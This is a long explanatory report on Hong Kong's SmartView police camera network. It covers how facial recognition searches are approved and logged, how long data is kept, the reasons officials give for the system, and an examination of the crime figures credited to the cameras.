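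The promise is harder to reconcile with the housing estates, which have attracted less attention than the malls. The funding paper refers to their "common areas". That could mean courtyards and covered walkways, which strangers pass through all day. If it also includes lift lobbies and the corridors outside people's flats, the cameras can record when tenants come home and who visits them. Tenants cannot avoid those cameras the way shoppers can avoid a mall's, by going somewhere else.

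## How does a police search for a face work, step by step?

According to the police, every search for a face on SmartView starts with an officer's request and ends with an officer's decision. This applies to both searches of recorded footage and alerts from live cameras.

The best-known example is from the tests in October 2026, when officers found a missing person in their eighties within 90 minutes of the report. The person had dementia, according to 森焱. No press account identifies the cameras that picked the person up or gives the number of strangers the software flagged first. It is also unclear whether the officers used recorded footage, a live alert or both. The case still helps explain the procedure, which the police have described only in general terms.

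### The request and the approval

The police say they will use facial recognition only to investigate crimes or find high-risk missing people. Their examples of high-risk people are elderly people with dementia and, in the statement Zhao reported, children lost in large crowds. The person in the October case clearly qualifies. An adult who left home on purpose is a harder case, because the relatives who report the disappearance may be the people that adult wants to avoid. Relatives supply a recent photograph and authorise its use, according to a Sing Tao Headline report relayed in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*. In the October case, the family or the care home may have done this.

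Only trained officers in designated posts may apply for a search, and an inspector or someone more senior must approve each one, 森焱 reported. The officers must also meet the two internal tests that apply to any SmartView footage: whether they need the system, and whether the cameras and times fit the case, according to the Chinese version of the anoni.net digest.

The October case would easily pass both tests, because officers on foot cannot look everywhere at once and a confused person in their eighties is in more danger with every hour. The relevant footage would come from cameras around the care home and along nearby bus and railway routes, starting when staff last saw the person.

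The necessity test is less certain to restrain officers. As reported, it applies to SmartView as a whole, so an officer could pass it by showing that the case needs camera footage. No report mentions a separate test of whether the case needs facial recognition, though officers could often watch the footage themselves instead. The police promote the function as a way to save that labour, so they are unlikely to intend it only for cases where watching by eye is impossible.

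Inspector is the force's lowest officer rank, above constables and sergeants, and graduates can join as probationary inspectors. An inspector's approval gives a second person a say and is quick enough for an emergency. If the rule already applied in October, the hour and a half included the application, the approval, the search and the officers' journey to the person. It is unclear whether the inspector can be on the same team as the officer applying. If so, a refusal would be less likely.

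In 2019 a lawmaker asked whether the police used real-time facial recognition and, if so, who supplied it and what was the lowest rank allowed to operate it, according to a Hong Kong Government record. For SmartView, the police have disclosed the lowest rank that can approve a search, but not the supplier or the lowest rank that can run one.

### The photograph

The software turns the photograph into a face template. A family's photograph of a missing person is often sharp and taken from the front. A photograph of a suspect may be a frame from a camera near the crime, taken from above and at a distance, and the police may not know who it shows.

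If officers have only a frame showing an unknown robber, SmartView can help them find where else he appeared. They cannot use it to learn his name unless they also compare the frame with photographs of people they can already identify. The police have spoken only of looking for faces on cameras. According to 森焱, in one police test the computer searched for a robbery suspect's face and detected where he appeared after the crime, and officers arrested him.

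In July 2025, Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung described the search more broadly, telling reporters that officers could enter a person's "identity or facial features", RTHK reported. If an identity is enough to start a search, the system has to get a photograph from somewhere. The force has pictures of people it has arrested, and the Immigration Department has a photograph of nearly every resident aged 11 or over for the city's identity cards. Leung may have been speaking loosely, and there is no report that SmartView uses identity card photographs. But the police have not published a list of the photograph collections that officers may use.

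### Searching recorded footage

For a retrospective search, officers choose the clips, cameras or period to search. The software reports possible matches, and officers can then check when and where the person in each one appeared.

In the October case, officers could have started with the cameras nearest the care home. If they had found a match at a bus stop, they could then have searched only the cameras along that bus route.

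A narrow search also produces fewer mistakes. Suppose 20 cameras each record 1,000 faces an hour and officers search three hours of footage. The software makes 60,000 comparisons. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons (again an illustrative figure), it will produce 0.6 false matches on average. Searching the same three hours on 11,000 equally busy cameras would take 33 million comparisons and produce about 330 false matches. The test of whether the cameras and times fit the case therefore protects strangers by reducing both how many the software analyses and how many it wrongly flags.

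The police also hide some private areas. In July 2025 they showed reporters footage in which the outside of a private building was "digitally blocked" and appeared pixelated, according to The Standard. It is unclear from the report whether the camera does this before it records, which would prevent anyone from searching for faces at those windows. If the system only does it on the officer's screen, the original picture may still exist.

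### Waiting for a real-time alert

For a real-time alert, officers enter the photograph, and the software checks every face on the chosen live cameras and alerts them when it finds a possible match. This would have been useful in October if the missing person was still walking around, because recordings only show where somebody has been.

Officers have less time to check an alert than a match in recorded footage, because the person may be on a train within minutes. With a recording, they can look at several frames, compare clothes and ask a colleague before anyone leaves the police station.

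The harm from a false match depends on the case. An officer looking for a missing elderly man can ask the wrong person his name and apologise, but one looking for an armed robber may stop and search a stranger. It would therefore make sense to use a lower threshold for missing people, which would produce more false matches but miss fewer of the people who need help. The police have not disclosed any threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether they do this.

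It is also unclear how long an alert stays active. Approval by an inspector is a much stronger limit if it expires after a day than if it lasts until the police find the person, which could take years for a fugitive.

### Does matching run all day?

After the November briefing, news outlets quoted Leung both as saying that facial recognition would not operate round the clock and as saying that it could run 24 hours a day, according to the anoni.net digest.

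These remarks are probably compatible. 森焱 reports the second as a comparison, with facial recognition being like having more officers watch the cameras 24 hours a day. Because computing power is limited, the police do not compare every face on every camera with those of wanted people all day, but they can do this on chosen cameras once an officer approves it. This is reasonably clear, though it rests entirely on what the police told reporters.

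Matching could still become almost continuous in busy places if alerts last a long time and the police have many open cases, because the busiest cameras may always have an active alert. With 300 alerts active on one camera, the software would compare each passer-by with 300 wanted people, even if nobody had set out to compile such a list.

The limit on computing power may also matter less over time. If the SmartView cameras with built-in facial recognition compute the templates themselves, the central computers only have to compare lists of numbers, which takes far less computing power than finding faces in video.

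The system could also compute and store templates of passers-by without comparing them with anyone, a possibility that the reported police statements neither mention nor rule out. This would make later searches much faster, because the software would not have to process the video again. It would also be consistent with a promise not to run matching round the clock.

### The officer's check and the log

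The police treat a possible match only as a lead, and officers decide what to do about it. In the October case the final check was easy, because officers could meet the person and confirm their identity. It is harder to confirm that a blurred figure in a recording is the suspect, because a resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead an officer.

The police have not described this check in detail. An officer who sees a high score before looking at the pictures may be more likely to accept the match. A second officer who compares the two faces without knowing the score or the first officer's opinion would be a better safeguard. It is unclear whether the police require this.

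The system logs every operation, and the police review the use of the function afterwards. On the eve of the launch, Police Commissioner Joe Chow said that the system must never be abused and was not for officers to use whenever they liked. He also referred to a principle of checks and balances, according to 星島日報.

A log can help catch an officer who misuses the system, such as one who searches for a former partner, if the reviewer compares the stated reason with a real case file. It is less useful if the reviewer only confirms that an inspector approved the search. The police have not said how many searches they review or who reviews them. The officer who applies and the inspector who approves both belong to the force, and there is no report of anyone outside it checking individual searches.

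### How long do the police keep the data?

The police keep ordinary footage for 31 days, according to their statement of 18 November, though some news outlets gave the limit as 30. They keep facial recognition data for up to 180 days. Some early reports attributed the 180-day figure to unnamed sources, but The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026) attributed it to the force, and the police confirmed it in the same statement.

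If these limits applied to the October trial, police would have deleted the recordings of the missing person by early December 2026 but could keep the facial recognition data until spring 2027.

In July 2025 the police said they would keep footage longer if they needed it for an investigation or as evidence in court. The reports of the November briefing include a broader exception for data kept in the public interest. That could cover much more than evidence, depending on who decides and how strictly.

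Footage that officers save for a case can go into a separate store. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Funding proposals for information technology projects of the Hong Kong Police Force* (2024), the Security Bureau and the police asked for HK$359 million to build this store, the Centralised Digital Image Platform. It would replace the DVDs on which officers were still storing copies of videos, including recordings from cameras in public places.

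The platform would keep an encrypted master copy of the video for use in court and a working copy that authorised officers could find through tags and other information about the video. It would also record who used it. The police planned to open the platform in June 2026 and to add CCTV image processing and "map tracking" in February 2027.

The paper describes the platform as a store for images with "evidential or intelligence value". Intelligence is the wider category, because a video can be useful to the police even if they never take anyone to court. The description of the platform gives no date for deleting videos, so footage of someone who happened to walk past a crime scene could stay there long after SmartView has deleted its own copy.

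### Whose faces are in the 180-day data?

Even a search for one missing person produces templates of strangers. The police could delete these when the search ends or keep them for 180 days. If the system also computes templates in the background, the police could keep data on people who passed cameras that no officer had searched. According to the Chinese version of the digest, news reports up to 8 November did not make clear whether the data covers only the people searched for or everyone who passes a camera. The police statement of 18 November, as Zhao reported it, did not clarify this either.

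News outlets also differed about what the data contains. Hong Kong Free Press and The Collective HK described it as records such as times and places. ID Tech, a trade news site, wrote that it includes photographs of faces. Sing Tao Headline referred to "feature data", which probably means templates.

If the police keep only a record that a wanted man passed a certain camera at 3.40 pm, they can look up his movements again but cannot use the record to search for anyone else. If they keep templates or photographs of everybody who passed that camera, they can enter a new face months later and find out whether that person was there.

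An unnamed source told HK01 that after the footage is gone, the police can still use the data to find when, where and on which camera a person they searched for appeared. This could be true whether the police store old search results or everyone's templates.

The police's reasons for the longer period, as reported by Sing Tao Headline, are a better clue. One was that some crimes may have happened six months or a year earlier. Suppose a burglary takes place on 1 March, and the police first suspect a particular man on 1 July, long after they deleted the March footage. If they had kept everyone's templates, they could enter his photograph and learn that he had passed a camera near the house that night. Data kept only on people they had already searched for would not include him, because nobody was looking for him in March.

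So the argument about old cases suggests that the police keep data on more people than those they search for. If they keep data only on the people they search for, the longer period adds little, because they can already keep footage they need for an investigation. The longer period might still help when officers drop a case and reopen it a few months later. The argument also does not fit the 180-day limit very well, because the facial recognition data would be gone after a year too.

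The other reason was that feature data takes up very little space. A rough calculation supports this. A template of 512 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up about two kilobytes. Suppose a camera records 10,000 faces a day and its video takes up four megabits per second:

| Data from one camera | Space |
|---|---|
| Video for 31 days | about 1,340 GB |
| Templates of every face for 180 days | about 4 GB |
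| The same templates, each with a small 20-kilobyte photograph | about 40 GB |

Under these assumptions, everyone's templates would take up less than 0.3% as much space as the video, or about 3% with the photographs included. The police are right that the data is small, but it would be small even if it covered everybody. If it covered only the people they searched for, it would take up so little space that the police would have little reason to mention storage. This is weak evidence that the data covers more people than that, since an officer might mention storage anyway when a reporter asks why the police keep the data for so long.

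Other police statements suggest a narrower practice. The police say they use the function only in specific cases, and the lack of computing power makes it unlikely that the system analyses every face in the city. Perhaps they keep the templates of everyone in the footage they search, but do not analyse other footage. This would fit both the reasons they gave and their statements about limited use. It is only a guess, which the police could easily confirm or correct.

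Keeping facial recognition data longer than footage also makes a match harder for an officer to check. After 31 days, the officer may no longer be able to watch the video. If the police keep photographs of the faces, the officer can compare those. With only a template and a record of the time and place, the officer would have to rely on the software's score or find other evidence.

### What have the police not disclosed?

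These are the main gaps in what the police have made public about a search:

| Undisclosed | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm and its supplier | How well the software does in independent tests |
| The match threshold | How the police weigh false matches against missed people |
| The photograph collections officers may use | Whether a name is enough to start a search for any resident |
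| Any list of wanted people, and the rules for adding and removing them | How many people the software looks for on live cameras |
| How long an alert lasts | How often an inspector has to reconsider it |
| The number of requests, refusals, searches and alerts | How often officers use the function and whether inspectors ever refuse |
| Whose faces are in the 180-day data | Whether the police can trace the past movements of people they did not suspect at the time |
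| Whether people can ask to see their own facial recognition data | Whether someone could discover a false match |
| The privacy impact assessment | What risks the assessors found and whether the police followed their advice |

Chow's reason for secrecy, that criminals could use technical details to avoid detection, applies to some of this information. A wanted person who knew about an alert might leave the city, and precise information about the software could help people choose a disguise. But knowing the number of searches last year, or the share that inspectors refused, would not help a robber avoid detection. The police could also publish the rules for a wanted list without publishing the names on it.

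According to the digest, the police said they based their operating procedures on an independent privacy impact assessment and on discussions with the Privacy Commissioner's office. They could also publish that assessment without the passages that would help criminals. This would show how thorough it was, and thoroughness may vary a good deal between police systems. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, the image platform's HK$359 million budget includes a total of HK$170,000 for a privacy impact assessment, a security risk assessment and an audit.

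## Why do the police say the city needs it?

Only some of the reasons the police give for SmartView are reasons to search for faces. Officers can watch a crowd or a flooded road with cameras alone, but facial recognition makes it much easier to find a wanted man among thousands of pedestrians. The longest official case for SmartView is in the Hong Kong Legislative Council funding paper of March 2026. That paper does not name facial recognition, so the arguments for using it come mostly from briefings and interviews.

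### Saving officers' time

The police say the software will free officers from watching footage so they can do work that needs their judgement. But they estimate that the time saved is worth only HK$19.7 million a year. If we assume an officer costs the government HK$700,000 a year, that equals the time of about 28 officers in a force of more than 25,000.

Speed is a better argument for facial recognition. Suppose a robber could have left by any of 20 streets, each with a camera, and officers need to check three hours of footage from each. One officer watching all 60 hours at four times normal speed would take 15 hours. Fifteen officers could finish in an hour, but few robberies would get 15 officers. With enough computing power, software could search the same footage before the robber gets home.

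### Finding suspects

SmartView could already help officers follow cars. Two days before facial recognition went live, 星島日報 reported in a headline that police had used the network to identify a suspicious vehicle and arrest a man over burglaries at two village houses. But officers can't use a number plate to follow a suspect who leaves on foot and takes the train, which is a large gap in a city where most journeys are by public transport. Chris Tang, the secretary for security, told lawmakers in October 2025 that AI would be used on people too, for example in "tracking a criminal suspect" (AFP, in NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition*, 2025).

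The comparison with cars is only partly valid. The law requires number plates so that others can identify a vehicle, and a driver who dislikes this can take the bus, but people take their faces wherever they go.

Ma reported that when Tang first announced the function in July 2024, he also linked it to the rise of crimes that use AI. This is one of the weaker arguments, because criminals use AI largely for online fraud, such as imitating a relative's voice, which street cameras cannot detect. The cameras might help officers find a fraudster they have already identified, or someone who collects the money in cash.

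The aim of finding suspects also explains why the police want cameras in places with little crime. The first phase concentrated on crime black spots, and the next phases add major roads, critical infrastructure, station entrances and transport interchanges. In February 2026 the police commissioner, Joe Chow, said busy malls were strategic because people passed by them, whatever happened inside, according to RTHK. A camera on a quiet corner can show which way a suspect went, but the same reasoning would justify cameras almost anywhere people walk, with no obvious limit. On their SmartView page, the police still say the programme is for places with "high crime rate and pedestrian flow".

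Chow also hoped facial recognition would deter crime by making would-be offenders think harder about the consequences, 香港文匯報 reported. Deterrence depends on what offenders believe about the system, so it could work even if the software often fails to recognise them. It would have less effect on people who act on impulse.

### Finding missing people

The police emphasized missing people at the November briefing, especially elderly people with dementia. This is probably their most persuasive argument for facial recognition, because someone with dementia may be unable to ask for help or remember an address, and being found benefits them. The police have also mentioned children lost in large crowds, though Zhao reported no example.

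A senior superintendent had already made the argument about missing people in July 2025, before the police wrote the funding paper. Yet the paper does not mention missing people, and the police's SmartView page does not list finding them among its purposes. The police may regard these searches as part of public safety, but on their page they describe public safety only as crowd management.

A system built only for missing people could be much smaller. Officers would need recent photographs from families and alerts on a limited number of cameras, and they would have little reason to keep facial recognition data for months after the person got home. Finding missing people is a reason to have facial recognition for emergencies, but the police need their other arguments to justify the rest of the system.

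### Managing crowds and storms

At large events, software can estimate how densely packed a crowd is and warn officers before it becomes dangerous. Officers can then close an entrance or send people another way. In the funding paper, the police link this to Hong Kong's position as an "events capital". *District governance*, from the government's news service, adds another use, monitoring high-risk locations during typhoons and other extreme weather.

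These are good reasons to have cameras, but not to search for faces. The police also expect the software to detect "high-risk behaviour" at events, but they do not define the term. It could mean climbing a barrier or starting a fight, or something more political at a demonstration.

### When did national security become a purpose?

The police listed three purposes in their first leaflet, *Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Televisions (“CCTVs”) Installation Scheme*: preventing crime, detecting crime, and preserving public order and safety. The leaflet is undated but probably comes from 2024, because it gives a figure of 2,000 cameras for "Phase 1 in 2024". By June 2026, the police's SmartView page listed four purposes, with "Safeguarding National Security" first, followed by the original three in the same words.

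It is unclear exactly when the police changed the page. In a 2025 interview, Tang justified the cameras by saying they help detect crime, and discussed national security separately, according to The Standard. On 3 October that year, AFP reported that the police said they needed SmartView to safeguard national security. This seems to be the earliest report of the police giving that reason.

No official explanation for the change is known. New legislation does not obviously explain it, because Beijing's law and the city's ordinance were both in force before the first cameras were installed in April 2024.

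The change may have been routine. In the same 2025 interview, Tang said the government would issue national security guidelines for every civil servant, from cleaners to policy officials. Officials who have to consider national security in all their work might put it first in any list of purposes without planning a new use for the cameras.

The wording of the list still matters because the police present it as a limit, so adding a purpose widens what they may do. At the November briefing, they said they would use the system only for national security, preventing and detecting crime, and public safety and order, according to the Chinese version of the anoni.net digest.

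### What does national security mean here?

In the funding paper, the police mention national security only to explain why they did not want an open tender, not to justify the cameras or as an expected benefit. RTHK reported that in February 2026 Tang also called the system crucial for national security when discussing the supply of equipment. Both statements are about protecting SmartView from outside interference, and neither explains how the cameras would protect the country.

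The police went further in their statement of 18 November. According to Zhao, they said they had designed the network to safeguard national security as well as to fight crime. This is hard to reconcile with the first leaflet, unless the police regarded national security as part of public order from the start. The statement gives no example of a national security use.

The best argument for using facial recognition on SmartView is that it could help prevent terrorism. Tang said in the 2025 interview that the threat level in Hong Kong was "moderate", and cited past incidents involving organised groups and lone attackers. If someone set off a bomb at a station, a quick search for that person's face might prevent a second attack. Even many people who dislike the cameras would probably accept that use. The police have not made this argument explicitly in their reported statements about SmartView.

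In Hong Kong, however, national security covers much more than bombs. One of Tang's examples for the civil service guidelines was a cleaner who finds pro-independence graffiti in a public toilet and has to report it. If the police treated the graffiti as a national security matter, searching nearby cameras for the writer would fit the first purpose on their page. By the time of the interview, the police had arrested about 330 people in national security cases and prosecuted 189. These numbers are small compared with ordinary crime, so national security might account for few searches, but those searches could involve people whose offence was something they said or wrote.

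National security offences are crimes, so the older purpose of detecting crime already covers them. A separate national security purpose adds something only if it allows other work, such as gathering intelligence on people the police do not yet suspect of an offence. If the police use facial recognition only for criminal investigations and high-risk missing people, as they have promised, the new purpose would allow such work only with ordinary footage, without facial recognition. They have not said whether they interpret the purpose this way. The successes officials have described involve ordinary crimes such as murder, robbery and wounding.

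### Do other places do the same?

The police name the United Kingdom, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Japan, mainland China and Macao as places where police use cameras in public. Their first leaflet gave figures for three of them. The last two rows below apply the leaflet's method to later totals for Hong Kong, using the land area that the leaflet's figures imply (2,000 / 1.8, or about 1,110 square kilometres).

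| Place | Cameras | Cameras per km² |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2022 | 7,300,000 | 30.4 |
| Singapore, 2021 | 90,000 | 128.6 |
| Macao, 2023 | 1,700 | 53.1 |
| Hong Kong, 2024 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Hong Kong, end of 2025 | about 11,000 | about 10 |
| Hong Kong, planned for 2028 | about 60,000 | about 54 |

In 2024 Hong Kong seemed far behind in camera density. With 60,000 cameras, its density would be slightly higher than Macao's and nearly twice Britain's, but still less than half of Singapore's. The comparison is therefore a better argument for the early expansion than for going past 60,000.

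The British figure is also a poor comparison. According to the leaflet's note, the numbers for Singapore and Macao cover cameras that the police installed, but the United Kingdom's total of 7.3 million must include a great many cameras in shops, offices and homes. Hong Kong's figure would be higher too if it included private cameras.

None of these numbers concern facial recognition. Chow made that comparison separately in February 2026, when he said that many places already used it. Other police forces do use the technology, but the rules vary widely, and the European Union bans most real-time use by police in public places.

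Chow also argued that attitudes to privacy had changed. He said that Hong Kong society had broadly opposed cameras 20 or 30 years ago, but "times have changed", and that people could now see cameras every few steps on the mainland and elsewhere. The number of cameras in other places doesn't show that people in Hong Kong accept them, let alone facial recognition. Chow had named public acceptance as one of the conditions for starting facial recognition, but RTHK's report of the interview includes no survey or other measure of it.

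### The case on privacy

The police also argue that the system takes little privacy away, and Tang assured lawmakers in February that the police would encrypt the data and control access to it. Outsiders can check very little of the official case:

| Claim | What is public |
|---|---|
| Cameras film only public places | The promise itself, but no rule on which areas of malls or housing estates count as public |
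| AI is only a tool, and officers decide | Police statements; the guidelines are internal |
| An independent consultant assessed the effect on privacy | The police's word that they commissioned the assessment, but not its findings |
| The Privacy Commissioner found the mall links lawful | The police's account of the commissioner's view |
| The Department of Justice advised on notices in malls | The police's account, through the press |
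| Data is encrypted and access is controlled | Tang's assurance, but no security audit |

The claim that AI is only a tool is more reassuring about mistakes than about privacy, because the software still processes the faces of passers-by even if it is only a tool.

Tang also said in February that any area with cameras would have notices. By October he thought people might not need to be told about linked cameras in malls. His February remark may have concerned only the cameras the police install, but lawmakers who heard it a month before voting on the funding could easily have understood it more broadly.

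The Privacy Commissioner's office has been less open than the police about its role. When the government was planning the expansion in October 2025, the office declined to say whether anyone had consulted it, AFP reported.

The privacy impact assessment may have a similar gap. In their first leaflet, the police said they had commissioned one "for installing CCTVs in public places", and the same sentence is still on their page. They probably commissioned it before they had firm plans for facial recognition. They did not make clear whether their current procedures are based on this assessment or on a new one that covers searching for faces.

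## Does the network solve or prevent crime?

SmartView has helped the police solve crimes, including some murders and robberies. It is much harder to tell how many of these they would have solved anyway, or whether the cameras prevent crime. Nearly all the figures come from the police and predate the launch of facial recognition.

In late April 2024, about half a month after the cameras in Mong Kok started working, Raymond Siu, then the police commissioner, gave the first count of cases credited to them. There were two serious cases, a robbery and one involving imitation guns, according to RTHK's *Police Commissioner praises Mong Kok CCTV cameras* (2024). Later counts appeared in government papers, an article by the lawmaker 陳克勤 (2024), *科技破案大勢所趨 加快運用提升治安*, and news reports such as Wong's *Hong Kong police to put up 6,400 more surveillance cameras* and RTHK's *CCTV cameras effective in stopping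 crime* (2025).

| Date of count | Cases | Arrests | New cases a month since the last count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2024 | 2 | – | – | RTHK |
| End of October 2024 | 46 | 72 | about 7 | 陳克勤 |
| Mid-December 2024 | 97 | – | about 35 | Wong |
| 21 July 2025 | 351 | – | about 35 | RTHK |
| 19 October 2025 | over 480 | over 840 | about 43 | *District governance* |
| January 2026 | 899 | – | about 120 | Hong Kong Legislative Council |
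| February 2026 | 990 | – | about 90 | Hong Kong Legislative Council |
| 31 October 2026 | 2,192 | 2,831 | about 150 | 陳嘉明 |

The police counted 990 cases in the 23 months up to February 2026, or about 43 a month. They counted another 1,202 over the next eight months, or about 150 a month. But the rate had already risen to about 120 a month between October 2025 and January 2026. These monthly figures are approximate because some sources give only a publication date or a month.

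### Why did the count speed up?

The growth in the police's own cameras, though the obvious explanation, does not fit the timing well. The number of these cameras roughly doubled between mid-December 2024 and July 2025 (counting two or three cameras to a unit, as The Standard does), yet the case count was still rising by only about 35 a month.

Linked cameras are a better explanation. The police were still planning the first links in July 2025, and by 19 October they had connected more than 5,000 cameras. They aimed to connect ten public housing estates, three cross-harbour tunnels and four border crossings by the end of the year, according to *District governance*. They also began reading number plates automatically in July. Officers may also have got used to checking SmartView first.

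Linking cameras to SmartView can raise the number of cases credited to it without solving any more crimes. A case counts towards SmartView if an officer finds the footage in the system, but not if the officer gets the same footage from a housing estate's management.

The number of arrests per case has also fallen, from about 1.75 up to October 2025 to about 1.2 for the cases added over the following year. The newer cases may be smaller, such as thefts by one person, or the police may more often be linking one thief to several thefts. The police may also have started to count cases in which the cameras played a smaller part.

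### What does "assisted" mean?

The funding papers do not define "assisted", which could describe a robbery in which a camera provided the only clue, or an assault in which the victim named the attacker and officers used footage only to confirm the route home. RTHK went further, reporting that officers had solved the first 351 cases "based on the camera footage".

The Standard broke down part of that total into 157 thefts, 37 burglaries and five homicides. The homicides are the most serious cases but probably the weakest evidence that SmartView helps police solve more crimes. Hong Kong's police solve almost all homicides, so a camera can usually only speed up the arrest. Excluding the deaths in the Wang Fuk Court fire, the city had 26 homicides in 2025, and only one remained unsolved, according to the Hong Kong government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2025*.

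A quick arrest matters in violent crimes because the offender may hurt somebody else first. The Hong Kong Police Force says it caught offenders within hours in some homicides and robberies. Cameras have more room to increase the number of solved cases for thefts than for violent crimes, because most thefts go unsolved.

The case counts leave out the times officers searched the footage and found nothing, and an arrest does not always lead to a conviction. The police could measure the benefit by comparing how many similar crimes they solved with and without usable SmartView footage.

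### How much of Hong Kong's crime is this?

Broadly, the police call a crime "detected" when they have solved it. The following figures come from the Security Bureau's *Law and Order* for 2023, the Hong Kong government's *Law and order situation in Hong Kong in 2024* and the Hong Kong Police Force's *Hong Kong Police Review 2025*. The number of detected crimes is calculated from the other two columns.

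| Year | Recorded crimes | Detection rate | Detected crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90,276 | 31.1% | about 28,100 |
| 2024 | 94,747 | 30.4% | about 28,800 |
| 2025 | 89,137 | 30.3% | about 27,000 |

SmartView assisted in roughly 700 cases in 2025, or between 2% and 3% of all detected crimes. At the later pace of 150 cases a month, it would assist in 1,800 a year, or about 7%. Deception made up nearly half of all recorded crime in 2025 and mostly happens online or by phone. Without it, the share would be about 8%, if the police detected other crimes at the 2024 rate of 47.9%.

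The overall detection rate hardly changed as the network grew, but this doesn't show that the cameras didn't help solve crimes. Even if all 700 cases would have gone unsolved without SmartView, they would have raised the 2025 rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A small change in the number of frauds could offset that increase. The detection rate for violent crime, where cameras should be more useful, rose by seven points to 58.7% in 2025. This is consistent with the police's account, though they also solve violent crimes in many other ways.

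### Did street crime fall by 42.5%?

In July 2025 Chow said street crimes such as car theft, pickpocketing, robbery, wounding and arson had fallen by up to 42.5% since the cameras went up. According to The Standard, the falls ranged from 4.2% to 42.5%, so 42.5% was the largest fall for any one type of crime. Neither The Standard nor RTHK named that crime.

The Standard wrote that the figures covered areas with cameras and used data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2025. The police probably compared the year before SmartView with its first year. Because the network was small for most of that first year, many of the areas had cameras for only a few months of it.

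The reports gave no figure for areas without cameras. If pickpocketing fell by 40% on streets with cameras and by 35% on similar streets without them, the cameras might explain the five-point difference, but not the whole drop.

In February 2026 the police published a longer comparison, the Hong Kong government's *Comparison of Street Crime Detection Rates and Figures* (2026). It compares street crime in 2025 with the 12 months before SmartView and shows falls ranging from 3.1% to 71.8%. It does not separate streets with cameras from streets without them.

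A rough comparison is possible with the same crimes in other places, such as shops, homes and car parks. Subtracting the street cases from the city's totals for 2023, published by the Hong Kong Police Force, and for 2025 gives the last column:

| Crime | Street, year before SmartView | Street, 2025 | Change on the street | Estimated change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickpocketing | 284 | 80 | −72% | −67% |
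| Theft from vehicles | 579 | 369 | −36% | −71% |
| Robbery | 43 | 29 | −33% | −31% |
| Snatching | 48 | 33 | −31% | −52% |
| Wounding and serious assault | 1,196 | 997 | −17% | −3% |
| Arson | 77 | 65 | −16% | −2% |
| Miscellaneous thefts | 2,505 | 2,136 | −15% | −14% |
| Indecent assault | 198 | 172 | −13% | 0% |
| Missing vehicles | 392 | 380 | −3% | −56% |

Wounding, arson and indecent assault fell more on the street than elsewhere, as one would expect if the cameras deterred people. Pickpocketing, robbery and miscellaneous thefts fell by about the same amount in both places. Theft from vehicles, snatching and missing vehicles fell more away from the street.

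These estimates are crude. The street figures for the year before SmartView start in April 2023, while the city totals start in January. This mismatch could change the results a lot for crimes with few cases, especially snatching. Many places off the street also have their own cameras, and many streets had no SmartView camera. Still, the table gives little reason to credit the cameras with the largest falls.

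### Other reasons for the fall

The Security Bureau noted that crime was unusually low during the pandemic and rose afterwards. Pickpocketing rose from 185 cases in 2022 to 673 in 2023, after the border reopened, then fell to 476 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. The police used the year before SmartView as their baseline, which is a natural choice, but that year was during the rebound, so some of the later decline would probably have happened without cameras.

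Some of the falls in crime also came too early to be explained by SmartView. According to the Hong Kong Police Force, thefts from vehicles fell by 37.9% and snatching by 55.1% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. For nearly all of that time, SmartView had at most the 15 sets of cameras in Mong Kok. The police now attribute a 36.3% fall in street thefts from vehicles to the programme.

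The timing supports the police's case better for pickpocketing. It rose by 25.9% in the first half of 2024, but was 58% lower in the second half than a year earlier, as the police installed several hundred camera units. Pickpockets work in crowded streets, where the police put their first cameras, and have time to consider the risk. Cameras may well have contributed to the fall, although pickpocketing also fell sharply elsewhere.

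Crimes that cameras cannot affect declined as well. Blackmail fell by 44.8% in 2025, and more than three quarters of those cases involved "naked chat", in which criminals threaten to share sexual images they obtained online. Burglary fell by a third, and the police gave drone patrols part of the credit. Missing vehicles rose by 13.1%, even though SmartView had started reading number plates that summer. Half of the vehicles went missing in the northern New Territories, a large and partly rural area, so the rise is weak evidence about places with many cameras.

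In their review of 2025, the police nevertheless concluded from the figures that SmartView had a "highly positive impact" on preventing and detecting crime. Three days later, Chow said expanding the network would help keep crime rates under control, according to RTHK's *More CCTV 'puts police streets ahead in crime fight'* (2026).

The police could run a better test fairly easily. They did not install all the cameras at once, so they could compare crime around the first locations with crime around similar locations that got cameras a year later. They already have the necessary data, including the date of each installation.

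### Do the police solve more street crimes?

The February 2026 comparison also lists increases of 2.5 to 22.8 percentage points in detection rates for street crimes. The rate for robbery, for example, rose from 74.2% to 90.9%. But these rates seem to cover the whole city, including crimes indoors. The police recorded 29 street robberies in 2025, and no whole number of solved cases out of 29 gives 90.9%. Solving 60 of the 66 robberies recorded across Hong Kong would give that rate. The rates for snatching, wounding and theft from vehicles are also identical to the citywide rates in the Hong Kong government's *A Highlight of Crimes with Low Case Numbers/Arrest Figures* (2026), published the same day.

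The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. The Hong Kong government's *A Highlight of Crime Types with Low Case Numbers* (2024) gives a robbery detection rate of 82.5% for calendar year 2023. Measured from that figure, the improvement is 8.4 points, half as large as the one the police reported. The rate for wounding and serious assault barely changed, from 73% in 2023 to 73.1% in 2025.

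The police list arson among the street crimes that fell but leave it out of their list of detection rates. Its detection rate dropped from 48.4% in 2023 to 40.6% in 2025. They may have left it out because arson is rare and its rate can change a lot from year to year, but including it would have made the results look less consistent.

Evidence from 2026 is limited. In Kwun Tong, one of the city's police districts, crime fell by 6.6% in the first half of the year, but the detection rate fell from 21.2% to 18.6%, according to 觀塘警區's *2026年度警政大綱 半年進度報告* (2026). Violent crime fell by 31.7%, and its detection rate rose by 18.2 percentage points. As in the citywide figures for 2025, results were better for violent crime than for crime as a whole, but one district's figures cannot show whether SmartView was the cause.

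### What does research on cameras show?

Studies in other countries suggest that public cameras usually reduce crime modestly. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a summary for British police that the college updated in 2021, rates their effect on crime as an "overall reduction" and the evidence for it as "very strong". It rates the economic cost as "no information".

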